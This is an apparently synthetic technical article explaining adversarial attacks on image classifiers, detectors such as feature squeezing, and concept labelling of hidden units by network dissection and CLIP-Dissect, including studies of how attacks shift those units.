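# Detecting adversarial images with concept-labelled neurons: network dissection, witness neurons and adaptive attacks

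## Adversarial images, detectors and hidden units

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer, such as a wrong label for an image. Defenders can try to build a model that labels such images correctly, or they can leave the model alone and add a detector that flags them. Some detectors use hidden units inside the network that respond to things people have words for, such as noses or lamps. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed one such detector, AmI, for face recognition.

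### The classifier as a chain of layers

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into a new set. With $f^l$ for layer $l$ and $x$ for the image, the whole classifier is

$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(f^n(\cdots f^2(f^1(x)))).$$

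The layers between a network's input and output are called hidden layers. Each consists of units, also called neurons, and a unit's activation is its output for a given image.

In a fully connected layer, a unit's activation is a single number. The network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the input is (0, 1) and all biases are zero. The first set of weights produces the sums 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into activations of 1, 0 and 1. The next set of weights turns those into 3, −2 and 8, so the activations of the second hidden layer are 3, 0 and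 8. A working classifier does the same arithmetic with far more units and with weights learned from labelled pictures.

In a convolutional layer, the network slides one small set of weights across the image, so a unit is a whole channel and its activation is a map of numbers, one for each position. This map shows where in the image the unit fires. Network dissection, which labels units with concepts, depends on this location information.

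The last layer before the softmax outputs one number per class. These numbers are the logits, written $Z(x)$. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users of the network treat as probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}.$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. The class with the largest value is the predicted label. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so a lead of 2 always makes one class about 7.4 times as probable as another.

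### How small is a small perturbation?

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and looks for an image close to the original that the network classifies as $t$. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label. This difference matters a lot in face recognition, because a targeted attack lets one person pass for a specific other person.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three distances commonly used to measure how close an adversarial image is to the original. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values in a greyscale image run from 0 to 1, shifting 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives a perturbation with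 an $L_0$ size of 100, an $L_2$ size of 1 and an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1. Turning one pixel from black to white also has an $L_2$ size of 1, but its $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ sizes are both 1. An $L_0$ limit therefore permits large changes to a few pixels, while an $L_\infty$ limit permits small changes to every pixel. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three matches human perception exactly.

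It was at first unclear why such small changes work. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this by addition across many inputs. If an attacker moves each of the $n$ inputs to a weighted sum by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, the sum moves by more than 10, enough to reorder a set of logits. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. They demonstrated this by changing GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007,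 the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

### The standard attacks

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Let $J(x, y)$ be the cost that the network's designers minimised in training, which is low when the network gives the true label $y$ a high probability. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, which direction raises the cost. The attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

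$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so the attack needs very little computation. It is also crude, because the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss a full step away.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. In their basic iterative method (BIM) the attacker starts from the original image and repeats

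$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\},$$

where the clipping operation pulls any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and also keeps it within the valid pixel range. They moved each value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at every step, and for an $\varepsilon$ of 16 they took 20 steps. They also described a targeted variant. The attacker picks the class that the network considers least likely for the image and steps so as to lower the cost of that class, which yields mistakes such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

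Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from a random point inside the permitted region. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form standard. The attacker can restart it many times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images and found that the final loss hardly varied, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and they did not rule out rare, much stronger perturbations that such a search would miss.

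FGSM, BIM and PGD all fix a budget $\varepsilon$ and do as much damage as they can within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves a chosen target $t$. In its $L_2$ form the attacker uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

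The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The difference inside $\ell$ is the score of the strongest rival class minus the target's score, so it is negative once the target scores highest. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The attacker uses binary search to find a value large enough to change the label but not so large that the image changes more than necessary.

The parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how far the target's logit must lead the highest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops rewarding progress as soon as the two are level, which produces a low-confidence example just across the boundary. With $\kappa = 5$, the term keeps rewarding progress until the target's logit leads by 5, at which point the network assigns the target about 148 times the probability of the runner-up. A high-confidence adversarial example is one that the network gets wrong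 by a wide margin, and it usually requires a larger perturbation.

Confidence matters because high-confidence adversarial examples are more likely to transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked the first. The share of examples that also fooled the second rose steadily as they raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was defended with defensive distillation, they needed a $\kappa$ of 40 to reach that level. Stopping only low-confidence examples may therefore show little more than that a defence can change a classification when the top two classes score almost equally.

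Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the loss and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. $\ell$ uses logits because losses built directly on probabilities tended to do badly. Softmax flattens out when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so the gradient was around $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one, and no single $c$ suited the whole search. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their $L_2$ attack reached randomly chosen targets every time, compared with 99% for the iterated sign method and 2% for the single-step method, FGSM. A detector's success against FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence that it would detect stronger attacks.

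### Hardening a model and detecting bad inputs

Hardening means changing the classifier so that adversarial examples no longer fool it. The main technique is adversarial training, in which the designers attack the network throughout training and teach it the right labels for the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisers,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right],$$

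in which the attacker picks the worst perturbation $\delta$ from the permitted set $S$ and the designer picks the weights $\theta$ that keep the loss $L$ low even so. In 2017 their best networks kept an accuracy of 89% on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10. The method is expensive, since every round of training requires fresh attacks, and it protects against the kind of perturbation that the designers had in mind.

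A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags inputs that shouldn't be trusted. This goal is more modest but often useful. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the examples of a drone that returns to base when it detects an adversarial input and an online service that blocks clients who keep submitting them.

A detector's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both are needed, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The proportion of inputs that are adversarial also matters. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial and the false positive rate is 5%, the operator gets about 500 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. The detection rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Xu and colleagues report it only for adversarial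 examples that fooled the classifier, and list failed attempts separately.

A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three cases:

- An oblivious attacker (their term is "zero-knowledge") attacks the classifier without using any knowledge of the detector.
- An adaptive attacker ("perfect-knowledge") knows the detector and its parameters, and searches for an image that fools the classifier and passes the detector together.
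- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its designers trained it, but has no access to the trained detector itself. Such an attacker can build a substitute, attack that, and hope that the result transfers.

A later review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), sorts attackers in much the same way.

The gap between the first two cases can be large. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined was a classifier with an extra output class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of examples from an oblivious attack. When they ran the same attack on the network with the extra class included, it succeeded every time, and the detector raised the average $L_2$ distortion by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. An adaptive attack can be hard to design, however, because the attacker needs a loss that covers both fooling the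 classifier and evading the detector, and that suits gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious loss often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

### Feature squeezing

Tao and colleagues compared AmI with feature squeezing, a detector by Xu and colleagues that shares its basic idea. Feature squeezing relies on the observation that a picture contains much more detail than anyone needs to recognise it. Removing some of that detail should leave the label of an ordinary picture unchanged, but may remove an adversarial perturbation, which consists of fine detail.

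Xu and colleagues used two kinds of squeezer. The first reduces colour depth. To go from 8 bits to $i$ bits, it multiplies each pixel value (between 0 and 1) by $2^i - 1$, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. At 1 bit every value becomes 0 or 1, so shifting a nearly black pixel by 0.3 has no effect on the squeezed image. The second kind smooths the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Smoothing works well against $L_0$ attacks, whose scattered, extreme pixels resemble specks in a photograph.

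The classifier then makes two predictions, one on the image and one on the squeezed copy, and the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{score} = \|F(x) - F(x_{\mathrm{squeezed}})\|_1.$$

The score is 0 when the predictions agree exactly and 2 when the network is certain of one class before squeezing and of another after. With several squeezers, the detector takes the largest score. It classifies an image as adversarial if the score is above a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that no more than 5% of harmless images exceeded, so the method needs no examples of attacks in advance.

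| Images | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

These results are for the best combination of squeezers on each dataset, tested against up to eleven oblivious attacks. On ImageNet the false positive rate exceeded the 5% target on images that had not been used to set the threshold. Detection rates for individual attacks could also fall far below the average. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every successful example from the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack but only 21% of those from FGSM, the crudest attack. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large for squeezing to remove.

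Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, on MNIST alone, using Warren He and colleagues' version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which adds a penalty on the detector's score. With no limit on the perturbation, it succeeded on 68% of images when untargeted, and on 44% or 24% when targeted, depending on the target. Many of the resulting images looked plainly wrong to a human, and when Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But clipping a finished perturbation is a weaker test than searching within the limit from the start. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

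Squeezing treats all fine detail alike, regardless of what the picture shows or which parts of it the classifier used. Tao and colleagues objected that it can destroy detail the classifier needs. In their opening example, a perturbed photograph of the actress Isla Fisher leads a face recognition network to name the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth are almost unchanged, so they reasoned that the wrong answer cannot depend on them. This does not necessarily follow, because a perturbation that leaves a nose looking the same to a person may still disturb the units that respond to noses. Still, if researchers can identify those units, they can test whether a detector can tell if a prediction rests on features that a person would recognise.

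## Labelling units with concepts by network dissection

Network dissection finds hidden units that respond to things people have words for. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it for convolutional networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). They treated each unit as a rough tool for outlining objects. If the regions where a unit fires most strongly tend to coincide with lamps, its label is "lamp".

### From activation maps to labels

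The procedure needs images whose pixels are already labelled. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), which has 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

To label a unit $k$, the researchers take these steps:

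1. Run every image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These form the mask $M_k(x)$, the region where the unit fires.
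5. For every concept $c$, compare this mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels labelled $c$, and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

6. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided its IoU is above 4%.

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit whose activations are generally large gains no advantage. The intersection and union are each summed over many images before the division, so firing in an image without lamps lowers a unit's score for "lamp" by adding to the union but not to the intersection. For each concept, Bau and colleagues counted only images with at least one label of the same category, since some of the collections in Broden have no labels for, say, textures. The procedure requires only forward passes, not training.

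Pixel labels are expensive because people have to draw them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which object. This let them use photographs that no one had labelled.

| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
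| A unit fires on | its top 0.5% of activations | its top 1% of activations |
| Images | Broden | held-out photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes |
| Source of object labels | people | a segmentation model |
| Number of concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
| Minimum IoU | 4% | 4% |

The 2020 list is longer mainly because Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each of 335 objects as separate concepts. It leaves out textures and whole scenes. The segmentation model makes many mistakes, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. Errors in these reference labels can therefore lower a unit's score.

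### How to read an IoU score

Suppose a unit fires on 1% of all pixels, a concept covers 2%, and they overlap on 0.3%. Together they cover 1 + 2 − 0.3 = 2.7% of the pixels, so the IoU is 0.3/2.7, or 11%, well above the 4% minimum. But only 30% of the area where the unit fires shows the concept, and the unit misses 85% of the concept's area. If the IoU were exactly 4%, the overlap would be about 0.12% of pixels, and about 88% of the area where the unit fires would be outside the concept.

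Such a score is still much better than chance. If the same unit fired at random, it would overlap the concept on 0.02% of all pixels (1% of 2%), for an IoU of about 0.7%. With a 1% threshold, random firing gives an expected IoU of at most 1% for a concept of any size.

The threshold also caps the score. The highest possible score is the smaller of two areas, the one where the unit fires and the one the concept covers, divided by the larger. If a unit fires on 1% of pixels and a concept covers 10%, the score can't exceed 10%, even if the unit fires only on that concept. With the 0.5% threshold from 2017, the cap for that concept is about 5%. At a 1% threshold, a concept that covers more than a quarter of all pixels, or less than 0.04%, can never reach a score of 4%.

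This makes it hard to compare scores for different concepts. An IoU of 9% would be close to perfect for something that fills a tenth of every picture, but mediocre for something that fills a hundredth. The best-match rule also favours concepts that cover about as much area as the region where the unit fires. Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that changing the 4% minimum changed the number of labelled units but left the ranking of networks stable. That justifies the rule for comparing networks, which was their purpose, but gives less assurance that a particular unit's label is right.

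### Labelled units in a scene classifier

The 2020 study examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Among the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, Bau and colleagues found units that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) and slightly more parts (25). The 2017 study had found a similar progression in AlexNet, a smaller network, where colours and textures dominated the early layers and objects and parts appeared mostly in the last.

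VGG-16's training labels named only scenes, not these objects. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the closest training labels were places such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and photographs of those places don't always contain an airplane. Bau and colleagues then checked the unit's label on ImageNet, whose images had not been used in training or labelling. They classified an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would score 50%. A unit with a modest IoU can therefore be quite informative about whether an object is present. This may be partly because IoU also penalises a bad outline, and this layer's maps have only 14 by 14 positions, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the image.

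A unit can match a concept even if the network doesn't use that unit. Bau and colleagues tested for this by setting units' outputs to zero, without retraining, and measuring how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced performance on the training images, then removed whole groups and measured the effect on held-out images. The results for "ski resort" were as follows.

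| Units left in conv5_3 | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the network's 512 units left it barely able to recognise ski resorts but hardly changed its overall accuracy. Keeping only those 20 units let it recognise ski resorts almost as well as before but do little else. The pattern was the same for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

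The four most important units for ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Bau and colleagues picked them for their effect on accuracy, regardless of their labels, so it is encouraging that the labels make sense. They also found that units important to many scenes tended to have higher IoUs than units important to one or none. But removing a unit removes its response to everything, including things outside its labelled concept, and the toy case shows how large that remainder can be. The test is therefore strong evidence that the network needs these units to recognise ski resorts, but weaker evidence that it needs them because they respond to snow or trees.

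### The rotation test

Labelling single units makes sense only if concepts line up with single units, which is not guaranteed. If we replace two units' activations $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, the next layer can still recover $a$ and $b$ with a suitable change of weights. But if $a$ responded to lamps and $b$ to beds, each new unit would respond to a mixture of the two.

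Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, a unit's label would not show that the unit was special, since a random mixture would be just as easy to label. In 2017 Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the layer's output $f(x)$ by a random rotation $Q$, which mixes all 256 units as the example mixes two. The network still gives the same answers if the rest of it, $g$, is replaced by $g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r)$, which undoes the rotation before applying $g$. They then ran network dissection on the mixtures.

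The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. With partial rotations, the number of concepts fell steadily as the rotation grew. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet's objects, and the number of concepts clearly dropped in both. They also retrained the top layers of a network on rotated and unrotated input. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without, so the network could use the mixtures about as well as the original units.

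These results are good evidence that training tends to align concepts with individual units, at least in these networks. They also show that two networks can classify equally well while only one has units worth labelling, so an accurate classifier may have no labels useful to a detector. Alignment also depends on the training method. Bau and colleagues found far fewer matches in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, although its accuracy was slightly higher. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its layers as it learns.

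### CLIP-Dissect, a labeller without pixel labels

Network dissection can use only concepts that a person or a segmentation model has outlined. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed this restriction by using CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP's designers trained the two encoders together on captioned images, so that they produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. CLIP can therefore score how well any word fits any picture.

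The researcher supplies a set of images without labels and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words for most of their experiments. The method has three steps:

1. Encode every image and every word with CLIP, and take the inner product of each pair. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per word.
2. Run the same images through the network under study. For each unit, average the activation map of each image into a single number.
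3. Choose the word whose column best matches the unit's activations across the images.

The third step depends heavily on what "best matches" means. Oikarinen and Weng obtained their best results with a score called SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information). For a word $t$ it is

$$\sum_x \log\bigl(1 + w(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$, and $w(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is an example of what the unit responds to. They set $w$ to 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, lowered it evenly to 0.97 for the 100th, and used 0 for all others. An image with a weight of 0 contributes $\log 1 = 0$, so only the top 100 images count. The last term, with $\lambda$ set to 1, penalises words that fit the top images of most units in the layer and so reveal little about this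 one.

To check the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used a network's final layer, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class. They compared the two methods on a ResNet-18 (another convolutional network) trained on scenes, using the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 58% of units and network dissection for 44%, although only network dissection used the pixel labels. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect labelled 95% of units correctly. Replacing SoftWPMI with plain cosine similarity reduced this to 16%.

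CLIP-Dissect is also faster, labelling five layers of ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with more than 4 hours for network dissection on the same hardware. Final-layer units are an easy test of its labels, because the network is explicitly trained to make each one stand for one named class. When Oikarinen and Weng examined 500 randomly chosen units, they judged about 66% of the labels to be a good match. Averaging the activation map also discards information about where a unit fires, which makes low-level concepts harder to identify.

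CLIP's own associations can also enter the labels. Using a set of small photographs that contained no dogs, CLIP-Dissect still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units in the final layer. The breed names must have come from what CLIP associates with the photographs that activated those units, so a label can name something that none of the images showed.

### Missing concepts and units with several meanings

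Neither method can assign a concept that is missing from its list. In network dissection, a unit that responds cleanly to something absent from Broden gets a poor label or none. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no simple meaning.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, measured how often a fixed list misses a better label. Their method starts with the names of ImageNet's classes. A language model is given the best-scoring labels so far and proposes a new one, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the method chooses the label with the highest score. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, the language model proposed the chosen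 label for 25% of units, rather than it coming from the original list. The initial labels still matter, because the search failed on a unit for graduation clothes when none of them was related to such clothes.

A harder problem is that many units respond to several unrelated things. Bau and colleagues' 2017 examples include a unit that fired on both horses and dogs and another that fired on white ellipsoids and jets. Network dissection keeps only the top label, so labelling the first unit "horse" omits its response to dogs. Some later methods allow compound labels such as "cat or dog", or weighted sums of concepts. These describe units better but are harder to read. A defender selecting a network's "nose units" must also decide whether to include a unit that responds partly to noses and partly to something else.

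### How well do labels describe a unit?

Researchers usually check a unit's label by showing people the images that activate the unit most. In 2017 Bau and colleagues showed raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk 15 such images per unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units whose description people had already agreed on. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of network dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Zhou and colleagues break down the last layer's results by type of concept, with raters accepting 75% of object labels but only 39% of texture labels.

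This check can miss labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the flaw with a unit that fires on pets. Every image that activates the unit shows a dog or a cat, so a rater would accept "pet" but would also have to accept "animal". To see that "animal" is too broad, the rater would need to look at images of bears and flamingos, which don't activate the unit. IoU distinguishes the two labels, giving "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5 on the paper's six example images.

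They turned this into two tests of 18 scoring methods. One test deleted half of a concept's labels at random, and the other added random labels until there were twice as many. A sound score should get worse in both. The share of top images that fit the label, which raters usually judge, never got noticeably worse when labels were added. IoU passed both tests, and so did correlation, which uses a unit's full range of activations, while IoU uses only the region above a threshold. On units whose function was already known, correlation ranked right labels above wrong ones better than IoU did (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

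Network dissection's score is therefore reasonable, but it covers only the top 0.5% or 1% of a unit's activations. In a second study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked how well labels describe activations of every size. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how far each label applied to each image in ImageNet's validation set, and correlated the estimates with the unit's activations. For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for network dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.24 for the best method that gives one concept per unit. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in activation that a label accounts for, about 1.5% to 6%.

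A check with human raters on 100 units from each of two networks produced correlations of the same order for CLIP-Dissect and the four other methods tested. Allowing more concepts helped somewhat. For one method, which builds labels from ImageNet's class names, the correlation rose from 0.18 with a single concept to 0.29 with an average of 4.4, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

These figures probably understate somewhat how well network dissection works. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that Broden lacks the animal species that matter in a network trained on ImageNet, and that the method might do better on scene classifiers or earlier layers. The size of the correlations also depends on the set-up. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used SigLIP, but for CLIP-Dissect on the same kind of network they obtained 0.03, compared with 0.19 for Oikarinen and colleagues. Labels consistently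 describe a unit's strongest responses far better than its ordinary ones. The designer of a detector that compares activations of all sizes therefore cannot assume that every change in a "nose" unit's activation is a response to noses.

### Corrupting the probing images

Labels also depend on the images used to find them. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, altered these probing images without changing the network. Their example is an auditor who uses images provided by a company to check its model for units that respond to skin colour. If the company can change the labels by slightly altering the images, the auditor can't trust the results.

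The paper's first experiment added Gaussian noise to every probing image and counted the units in conv5_3 of a scene-trained VGG-16 whose labels changed. With a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 steps on the 0–255 scale), 6% of network dissection's labels changed, and with 0.05, 18% did. The paper's headline figure of 28% at the lower noise level is for MILAN, a different method that writes a short description of each unit. Earlier layers were more stable, and in conv3_3 fewer than 1% of network dissection's labels changed even at the higher noise level.

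Deliberate changes were far more effective. Srivastava and colleagues used projected gradient descent, the same method that attackers use against classifiers, but aimed it at one hidden unit. If the unit's current label is $c$ and the label they want is $t$, they look for a perturbation $\delta$ of each chosen image that minimises

$$\bar{a}_c(x + \delta) - \bar{a}_t(x + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

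where $\bar{a}_c$ is the unit's average activation over the pixels that show $c$, and $\bar{a}_t$ is the same for $t$. This makes the unit fire less on its old concept and more on the new one. They altered fewer than 10% of the probing images for each unit.

| Largest change to a pixel value | conv5_3 units with any new label | conv5_3 units with the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 71% | 8% |
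| 4/255 | 96% | 49% |
| 6/255 | 96% | 57% |

In one case, altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images by at most 3 steps out of 255 changed a unit's label from "bus" to "bed". The unit's new IoU with "bed" was 0.17, well above the minimum of 0.04, so the manipulation could not be detected from the score. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than those for colours and textures.

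The count includes every unit whose top label changed, even if two concepts had scored almost equally before, so some of the changes are probably minor. The deliberate attack also requires access to the probing images, which a defender can prevent by collecting and storing them securely. Random noise can change labels without an attacker, but a defender can test for this with little effort by labelling the units again on slightly noisy copies of the images and setting aside the units whose labels change.

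## Checking which units an attack changes

To design a detector that uses hidden units, one needs to know which units an attack changes. Several research groups have compared activations before and after attacks on object and scene classifiers, and their results mostly conflict with Tao and colleagues' assumption that attacks work mainly through units people can't interpret. Tao and colleagues proposed that a face recognition network identifies an ordinary photograph from features such as eyes and noses, but misidentifies an adversarial image because of the many units that stand for nothing a person would recognise. If that were right, units with clear labels would change little under attack, and the others would change a lot.

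### Units that follow the predicted class

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made 500,000 adversarial images from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Each image got ten wrong targets, the classes that the networks considered least likely. To avoid results that depended on one network's quirks, they attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together by minimising

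$$\lambda \, d(x, x') + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell(t, F_i(x')),$$

where $d$ is the $L_2$ distance between the original and altered images, $\ell$ is the loss of network $F_i$ for the target class $t$, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

For each unit, they collected the 1% of real images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most. In the real images, unit 147 in VGG-16's last pooling layer seemed to detect bird heads. In the adversarial images, it fired for many kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. It did not fire for adversarial images that showed birds, so its response matched the network's prediction rather than the image's content.

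To check this across all convolutional layers, Dong and colleagues compared the classes of the images that activated each unit most. Let $p$ be the distribution of classes among the real images. For the adversarial images, let $q$ be the distribution of their true classes and $\tilde{q}$ that of their target classes. The two similarities are

$$\mathrm{CS}_1 = \frac{p^T C q}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\sqrt{q^T C q}}, \qquad \mathrm{CS}_2 = \frac{p^T C \tilde{q}}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\sqrt{\tilde{q}^T C \tilde{q}}}.$$

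The matrix $C$ gives partial credit for related classes. Its entries are $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is now the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. Two kinds of cat that are two steps apart get 0.14, while a cat and a dog four steps apart get 0.0003. A unit with a high $\mathrm{CS}_1$ responds to what the image shows, and one with a high $\mathrm{CS}_2$ responds to the class the attacker chose. Units that specialised more narrowly in related classes had a lower $\mathrm{CS}_1$ and a higher $\mathrm{CS}_2$.

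Dong and colleagues concluded that such units do not truly detect objects, only patches that help to distinguish the output classes. This goes further than their evidence, because a unit that an attacker can fool may still detect birds reliably in ordinary photographs, just as the airplane unit in the scene classifier detected airplanes in ImageNet. Their choice of targets probably also exaggerated the effect, since making a network label a bird as the least likely class should require a larger internal change than making it label the bird as a similar animal.

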